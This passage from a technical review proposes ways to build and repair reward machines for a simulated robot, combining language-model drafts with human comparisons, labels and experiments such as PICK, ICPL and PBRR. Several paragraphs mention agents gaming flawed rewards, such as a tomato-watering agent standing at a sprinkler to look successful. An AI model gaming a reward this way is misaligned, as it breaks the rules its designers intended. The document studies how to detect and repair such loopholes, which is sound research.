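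The tasks should include some rules that common sense suggests, such as drying off before recharging, and some that it doesn't, such as washing the wheels. Participants would describe each task in their own words. The researchers could then record which rules each description left out, to see how often people omit a rule and how well each method works when they do.

Participants should have no training in automata or temporal logic. Each would work under several of the following conditions, with a different task each time and in random order:

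| Condition | Propositions | What the participant does |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | drafted | describes the task and revises the description |
| Draft, fixed propositions | written by an expert | describes the task and revises the description |
| Infer | drafted from the description | describes the task, then compares trajectories |
| Infer, fixed propositions | written by an expert | compares trajectories |
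| Draft and check | drafted | describes the task, then compares trajectories on which the draft might be wrong |

Test conditions with expert-written propositions let us separate errors in the propositions from errors in the machine. Without them, a learner given an expert's list might beat a drafting system only because the expert included a proposition about water and the drafting system did not.

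Each condition should get the same amount of human time, for example 15 minutes per task, including time spent writing descriptions. If a comparison takes ten seconds, that allows at most 90 comparisons. The expert's time also counts, divided among the tasks that share a list of propositions. Since time may run out before a learner finishes, it should be able to return its best machine at any moment. A learner like Shah and colleagues' could return the smallest DFA that fits the answers so far. It could also collect a few labels. Participants without training couldn't answer its equivalence queries, but traces on which candidates disagree could replace them.

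The main measure should be whether a machine gives the right rewards on a fixed set of simulated trajectories. Trajectories are better than traces because two machines with different propositions take different traces as input. The set must include plenty of rare but important cases, such as a wet robot at a charger, and some maps that the participants never saw. For each drafted proposition, a programmer who doesn't know the experimental condition could write a reliable labelling function, so that image recognition errors don't affect the result.

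The researchers should also train agents on the machines and count how often the agents break the intended rules. They must score the agents with the intended machine, because an agent can score very well on a faulty machine while breaking those rules. Finally, participants could rate their confidence in each machine, since a method that leaves them confident in a wrong machine is worse than one that leaves them unsure.

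If each participant contributed one machine to one condition, the experiment would need about 80 participants per condition to detect a difference between success rates of 60% and 80%. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. Several machines from the same person provide less information than the same number from different people, because someone who writes vague descriptions will probably do so every time.

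The most important comparison is between "infer" and "draft and check", where participants write a description and then answer the same kind of question. If "infer" produced more correct machines in the same time, people's comparisons would be better used to build a machine from scratch. That seems most likely for unusual rules, where a draft may start far from what the user wants.

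## Using comparisons to check and repair a draft

A user who starts from drafted machines only needs to answer questions about points where a draft might be wrong. If a language model writes four machines that all differ in meaning, three correct, well-chosen accept-or-reject labels are enough to leave one, because each label eliminates at least one draft. Roy and Huang's learner, which starts from a list of up to millions of formulas, needed about 16 labels. Starting from drafts helps only if one of them is right, or close enough for software to repair.

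### A procedure for checking drafts

1. **Draft.** One or more language models write about four machines from the user's description. Software removes malformed machines and merges equivalent ones.
2. **Find a difference.** Software runs two drafts side by side in a model of the environment and looks for a short, feasible trace that they judge differently.
3. **Ask.** The user watches a trajectory that produces this trace, and either accepts or rejects it or compares it with another. "Unsure" is also an allowed answer.
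4. **Discard.** Software drops a draft once enough answers contradict it.
5. **Edit.** If no draft is left, software searches for a machine that fits the answers, or the language model writes new drafts. Software checks every new machine against the answers collected so far.
6. **Train.** An agent learns from the surviving machine in a simulator, and the user judges what the agent does.
7. **Test.** The user judges a fresh random sample of trajectories. If the machine does badly, it goes back to step 5.

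Researchers have tested most parts of this sequence, but no published study seems to have tested all of it on reward machines, so the combination is a proposal. The closest work is PICK, a tool by Prasad and colleagues that covers the first five steps for regular expressions, temporal-logic formulas and access-control policies. People used PICK in the experiments, but they accepted or rejected short examples instead of comparing trajectories, and they worked from fixed descriptions, so they never had to ask for new drafts. Roy and Huang tested feasible traces and the final random sample, and Shah and colleagues tested the mixture of labels and comparisons, but both used a program in place of a human user. The training step comes from work on repairing handwritten reward functions.

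Two details of PICK are worth copying. When a user rejects an example, candidates that also reject it get no credit. Otherwise PICK could select a machine that rejects everything, even if the user never accepted an example. PICK also keeps the user's answers when they revise the description, and automatically applies them to the new candidates.

### When the draft leaves out a rule

Suppose the language model drafts the lava-and-recharge machine for a user who also wants the robot to dry off before recharging. The user prefers the trajectory [water, dryer, recharge] to [water, recharge]. Whether this is evidence against the draft depends on what a preference means.

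Hsiung and colleagues assume that preferences match reward values. The draft gives both traces a final reward of 1, so the user should judge them equal, and the user's preference for one refutes the draft. Shah and colleagues assume only that the user never ranks a failure as equal to or better than a success. The draft counts both traces as successes, and a user may prefer one success to another, so the same preference doesn't refute the draft.

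The next table shows which machines each answer rules out under the two assumptions. All four answers are plausible for a user who wants the drying rule.

| Question | Answer | Ruled out if preferences mirror rewards | Ruled out if they only respect membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| [water, dryer, recharge] or [water, recharge]? | the first | draft | neither |
| [recharge] or [water, dryer, recharge]? | the first, because it is quicker | draft and drying machine | neither |
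| [water] or [water, recharge]? | the first, because the battery is safe | draft and drying machine | draft |
| Is [water, recharge] acceptable? | no | draft | draft |

The stronger assumption makes the missing rule show up at once, but it also rules out the correct machine if the user cares about speed. A compromise would be to assume that people compare discounted total rewards. The drying machine then explains the first two answers, because it gives more discounted reward for a quick success than for a slow one, and none for a wet recharge.

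Under the weaker assumption, no comparison is certain to expose an omitted rule. A missing rule can only make a machine too permissive, so the draft accepts every trace that the correct machine accepts, and some others. If just one of two traces is acceptable, the user prefers it and the draft accepts it. If both are acceptable, the draft accepts both. Only a comparison of two unacceptable traces can contradict the draft, and only if the draft accepts one, rejects the other, and the user rates the accepted trace no higher than the rejected one.

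The choice of the second trajectory therefore matters. A user would prefer a wet recharge to a robot in lava, so that comparison would probably reveal nothing. The user may well prefer a robot that is wet but has not recharged to a wet recharge, which would show that the draft is wrong. But a user who sees a wet recharge as a partial success would still prefer it to no recharge. Asking the user to accept or reject [water, recharge] avoids this problem and needs only one answer.

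Comparisons work better when the draft contains a wrong rule than when it lacks one. Suppose the draft requires a visit to a dryer before any recharge. It then rejects [recharge] and accepts [dryer, water, recharge], while the drying machine does the opposite. Any preference between these two traces, or a tie, rules out at least one of the machines.

### Small edits and missing states

Once an answer has refuted the lava-and-recharge draft, no number of changes to its transitions or accepting states can repair it, because the draft has three states and the drying machine needs four. The draft reacts to four colours, so it has 12 transitions. Each could lead to one of two other states instead, which gives 24 one-edit variants. Changing whether a single state accepts gives three more, and all 27 are incorrect.

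The search has to be able to add a state. The new state needs four outgoing transitions with four possible destinations each, it can be accepting or not, and one of the 12 existing transitions has to lead to it. This gives 4⁴ × 2 × 12 = 6,144 variants, and exactly one of them is the drying machine. Eight labels are enough to find it:

| Trace | Label | Variants left |
|---|---|---|
| [water, recharge] | reject | 576 |
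| [water, dryer, recharge] | accept | 160 |
| [water] | reject | 96 |
| [water, dryer] | reject | 48 |
| [water, lava, dryer, recharge] | reject | 12 |
| [water, water, recharge] | reject | 6 |
| [water, water, dryer, recharge] | accept | 3 |
| [water, recharge, dryer, recharge] | reject | 1 |

The answer to the last question settles whether a wet recharge ruins the whole attempt, which the English description leaves open. The count of eight assumes that the user makes no mistakes. It also assumes that one extra state is enough, and a program wouldn't have that information in advance.

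Another way to repair an omission is to leave the draft unchanged, learn a second automaton for the missing rule, and require a trace to satisfy both. Shah and colleagues' learner found the drying rule this way. This method can only add rules. If the draft forbids touching water altogether, the two automata together will reject [water, dryer, recharge] even if the second one accepts it.

### An experiment on repairing drafted automata

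Nguena Timo, Rodriguez and Avellaneda (2026), in *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0*, tested several ways of repairing finite-state machines that GPT-4o had drafted. They generated random machines with five inputs and two outputs and described each one in English, with one sentence per transition, for GPT-4o to reconstruct. A program that knew the correct machine stood in for the human expert.

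| Repair method | Five-state drafts repaired | Ten-state drafts repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Tell GPT-4o which transitions are wrong | 2 of 2 | 9 of 9 |
| Show GPT-4o inputs with the correct outputs | 1 of 1 | 0 of 7 |
| Show GPT-4o one long sequence that tests the whole machine | 2 of 5 | not tested |
| Search a set of edits by asking the expert | 15 of 15 | 26 of 26 |

GPT-4o could follow instructions about specific transitions, but someone who can give those instructions already knows the correct machine. A user's answers are more like the feedback in the second row, where the model is told what should have happened but has to work out which transition is at fault. With that feedback, GPT-4o failed on all seven of the larger machines. Today's models are far ahead of GPT-4o and may do better, but conventional software can do this job reliably.

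The last method repaired the draft without GPT-4o. Nguena Timo and colleagues added alternative transitions to the draft, based on GPT-4o's most common mistakes, which were wrong outputs and missing transitions. A SAT solver then looked for input sequences on which the resulting candidate machines differed, and the expert supplied the correct outputs. Allowing every output to be wrong gives 2⁸ = 256 candidates for a machine with four states and two inputs, and 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion, for one with ten states and five inputs. The expert answered at most 89 questions for any ten-state machine, each about a sequence of no more than five inputs.

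The perfect score depended on help from the researchers. In 4 of the 15 smaller cases and 12 of the 26 larger ones, the set of edits did not contain the correct machine, and the researchers added the missing transitions themselves, which they could do only because they knew the answer. Without this help, the method could have repaired at most 11 of the smaller machines and 14 of the larger ones. The descriptions also named every state, so the experiment didn't test the problem in the robot's draft, where a state is missing because the user never mentioned the rule that requires it.

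### How many contradictions should count

People make mistakes, so a single contrary answer may say more about the user than about the draft. Suppose a draft is right with probability 0.95, which is roughly how often RM-VLM's drafts matched an expert's machine, and that users answer wrongly 15% of the time. Suppose also that a wrong draft always predicts the wrong answer and that the user's errors are independent. After one contrary answer, the probability that the draft is right is

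(0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) ≈ 0.77.

After two contrary answers, the probability that the draft is right is 0.37, and after three it is 0.09. Discarding the draft after one contrary answer would be a mistake about three times out of four. If the draft had started with an even chance of being right, one contrary answer would lower that chance to 0.15.

In practice, a wrong draft makes the right prediction about most trajectories. If it predicts the wrong answer to only a fifth of the questions, one contrary answer lowers the probability that the draft is correct from 0.95 to 0.91. Asking about traces on which the drafts disagree is therefore more informative. It is also doubtful that the user's errors are independent, since a user who misjudges one wet recharge may misjudge the next one in the same way.

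When Prasad and colleagues raised PICK's threshold from one contrary answer to two, the share of participants who eliminated every candidate fell by an average of 27%. But a fixed threshold becomes too strict as the number of questions grows. With a 15% error rate and ten questions, a correct draft has a 46% chance of receiving at least two contrary answers. A better rule would also count the answers that agree with the draft. Under the assumptions of the first calculation, one agreeing answer cancels one contrary answer.

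PICK also lists all the user's earlier answers so that the user can change them, and a change can bring back an eliminated candidate. This safeguard takes little effort because it doesn't require any new questions.

The final random test also has to allow for labeling mistakes. Roy and Huang's guarantee assumes correct labels, and a machine fails their test if any label contradicts it. With a 15% error rate and 60 labels, a perfect machine would pass about once in 17,000 attempts. The user could recheck each label that contradicts the machine, or the test could check whether contradictions are more frequent than the user's usual error rate would explain.

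### Faults that comparisons can't locate

If the propositions leave out water, a trajectory that crosses water and one that avoids it can both have the trace [recharge]. If a user accepts one and rejects the other, no reward machine over these propositions can satisfy both labels. In the data, this conflict looks the same as a careless answer. If the learner drops contradictory answers, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments, it may discard the only evidence of the missing proposition.

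A labelling error can produce the same pattern. When the robot's detector misses the water, the trace is again [recharge], and the user who saw the robot get wet rejects the trajectory. If the detector instead reports water on dry ground, the user rightly accepts a trajectory whose recorded trace is [water, recharge], and the software may remove a correct drying rule from the machine. About two thirds of the water reports from the detector described earlier are false, so this could happen often.

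Software can at least detect when a user gives different labels to trajectories with identical traces. It could show both again and, if the user confirms the answers, ask a factual question such as "Did the robot touch water here?" If water is already a proposition, a yes suggests a detector error. If the user gives a reason that no proposition covers, the list of propositions is incomplete. Showing users the traces in words would avoid labelling errors during questioning, but the errors would return once an agent trained on the machine.

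Comparisons of completed trajectories also do not reveal faults that affect only how an agent learns, such as the sparse or badly scaled rewards that people corrected in drafts for *ARM-FM*.

### Preferences that improved reward code

The best evidence that human comparisons can correct a language model's rewards comes from reward functions written as ordinary Python code. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write six reward functions for a simulated robot and trained an agent with each. A person watched videos of the six agents and picked the best and the worst. GPT-4 then received the code for both reward functions and records of how the rewards had changed during training, and wrote six new functions. Five rounds, plus a final choice among the winners, amount to 49 pairwise comparisons.

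On nine tasks with simulated preferences, ICPL did at least as well with 49 comparisons as conventional methods did with 15,000. But ICPL had a task description and the environment's code, while those methods learned the reward from scratch. A more informative baseline is the same language model writing 30 reward functions without feedback. The next table compares ICPL with this baseline. The model was GPT-4o when volunteers gave the preferences. Higher scores are better, and each score is the best of five runs.

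| Task | No feedback | Simulated preferences | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| ShadowHand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| AllegroHand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Human preferences helped, though less than simulated ones on four of the five tasks. The gains on Humanoid and AllegroHand were tiny compared with the variation between runs. Only five volunteers took part.

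Another task, which had no scoring rule, was to make a humanoid robot jump like a person. Without guidance, the robot usually lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never left the ground. By the fifth round, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body to jump, and 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred the result to the best jump produced without feedback. All 20 compared videos of the same two methods, so the vote shows that this result was better but not how reliably the method would produce it again.

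Yu and colleagues also report that volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds while new agents trained. The researchers left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because people couldn't tell from the videos whether it was obeying.

*REvolve* (2024) similarly uses human preferences to score GPT-4's reward functions, and the scores determine which ones survive to the next round of an evolutionary search. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model make the comparisons instead of people, and a person only wrote comments on the best agent of each round. Their system produced racing agents competitive with GT Sophy, which was trained with expert-designed rewards and had beaten top human players.

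Ma and colleagues also found a use for old comparisons. Before training an agent on a new reward function, they count how many of the n stored preferences it agrees with. If this number is P, the function's score is

(2P − n)/n,

which is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Only the best-scoring functions go on to training, a considerable saving when a full training run takes ten days.

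This filter suits automata because software can run a stored trace through a machine almost instantly. But reward machines often give two trajectories the same reward, and someone has to decide how to count these ties. The lava-and-recharge draft, for example, gives equal rewards to [water, recharge] and [water, dryer, recharge]. If a tie counts as disagreement, the filter penalises this draft for its missing rule, but it also penalises correct machines whenever a user prefers the faster of two successful trajectories.

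ICPL's way of revising rewards may carry over less well to reward machines. A slightly better Python function often produces slightly better behaviour, so the user has different behaviours to choose between in each round. A reward machine can be nearly correct without producing better behaviour. If it treats wet and dry robots alike, its agents may all recharge while wet, and then no video shows the user an alternative.

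### Repairing a reward or learning it from nothing

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, directly compared repair with learning from scratch. People had written the flawed reward functions, and a program supplied the preferences. Their method, PBRR, keeps the original reward r₀ and learns a correction g:

r(s, a, s′) = r₀(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

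In each round, an agent trains on the current reward. The user compares the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy, which can be mediocre, and a neural network adjusts g to fit the user's answers. In one test, an agent was supposed to water tomatoes but could earn the same reward by standing at a sprinkler that made them look watered. An agent trained on the flawed reward soon finds such a loophole, and the user's comparisons then expose it.

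If the reward disagrees with a human preference between two trajectories, it can be corrected by raising it for the preferred trajectory or lowering it for the other. PBRR favours lowering, because people who write rewards more often reward bad behaviour by accident than fail to reward good behaviour. It also discourages changes to the reward for trajectories that the original already ranked correctly.

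The researchers tested PBRR on lockdown policy, insulin dosing, traffic control and the tomato task. After two rounds, it was well ahead of every method that learned the reward from scratch, except in traffic control, where it tied with one. By the end, it matched or beat all of them in every environment. But starting from an existing reward was not enough by itself. Another repair method learned the same kind of correction, but without PBRR's preference for lowering rewards, and chose comparisons where its predictions were most uncertain. It performed much worse, even with many preferences.

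PBRR's bias would suit a draft that omits a rule, since such a draft is too generous in the same way. If a person prefers [water, dryer, recharge] to [water, recharge], the software should first consider rejecting the second trace. The bias would be harmful if the draft had invented a rule and was too strict.

The correction can't repair the robot's draft, however, because it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. These are identical when a wet robot and a dry one step onto the same charger from the same tile, and the draft's machine state is the same too, so no value of g can reward one and not the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' results give good reason to expect that repair will reduce the number of comparisons needed, but repairing an automaton also requires a search that can add memory.

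Training an agent on the draft still helps to find the error. If the shortest route to the charger runs through water, an agent that maximises the draft's rewards will take it, and the user will see the robot recharge while wet. This works even if all the drafts left out the drying rule and there is therefore no disagreement between them to ask about. If the shortest route is dry, the user will see nothing wrong.

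### Reasons to start without a draft

If the draft is wrong, software that considers only small edits to it may never reach the right machine, as in the 12 ten-state cases where Nguena Timo and colleagues had to add the missing transitions.

Drafts also determine which questions the user gets. As Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note, users may leave part of a task out of the description. If four drafts based on that description all ignore water, they give [recharge] and [water, recharge] the same label, and the user never gets a question about the difference in step 2. REMAP, Hsiung and colleagues' learner, avoids this problem because it tries every possible event in every state it has found. Starting from scratch this way is practical for the robot's four colours, but not for ten propositions that can be true in any combination.

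The third danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first suggestion. A user who has seen a plausible machine may judge trajectories by what the machine does instead of by what they wanted. In Prasad and colleagues' study of regular expressions, which tested something close to this, only half of the people who classified examples could see the candidates. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two groups on any of the four tasks.

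This is reassuring but not conclusive. With 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. On the task about times of day, 84% succeeded without the list and 66% with it, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). The participants also worked from a written description given to them by someone else. People who are still deciding what they want might be easier to influence.

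A few precautions would reduce these risks while keeping the drafts. The user could judge some trajectories before seeing any machine, and some questions could cover behaviour on which all the drafts agree. PICK lets users add their own examples, so someone who remembers the drying rule could add one that shows it. The answers remain valid even if every draft is wrong, because they are about the robot's behaviour, not a particular machine. Software should store the full trajectories with the answers, so it can relabel the trajectories if someone later adds a proposition for water.
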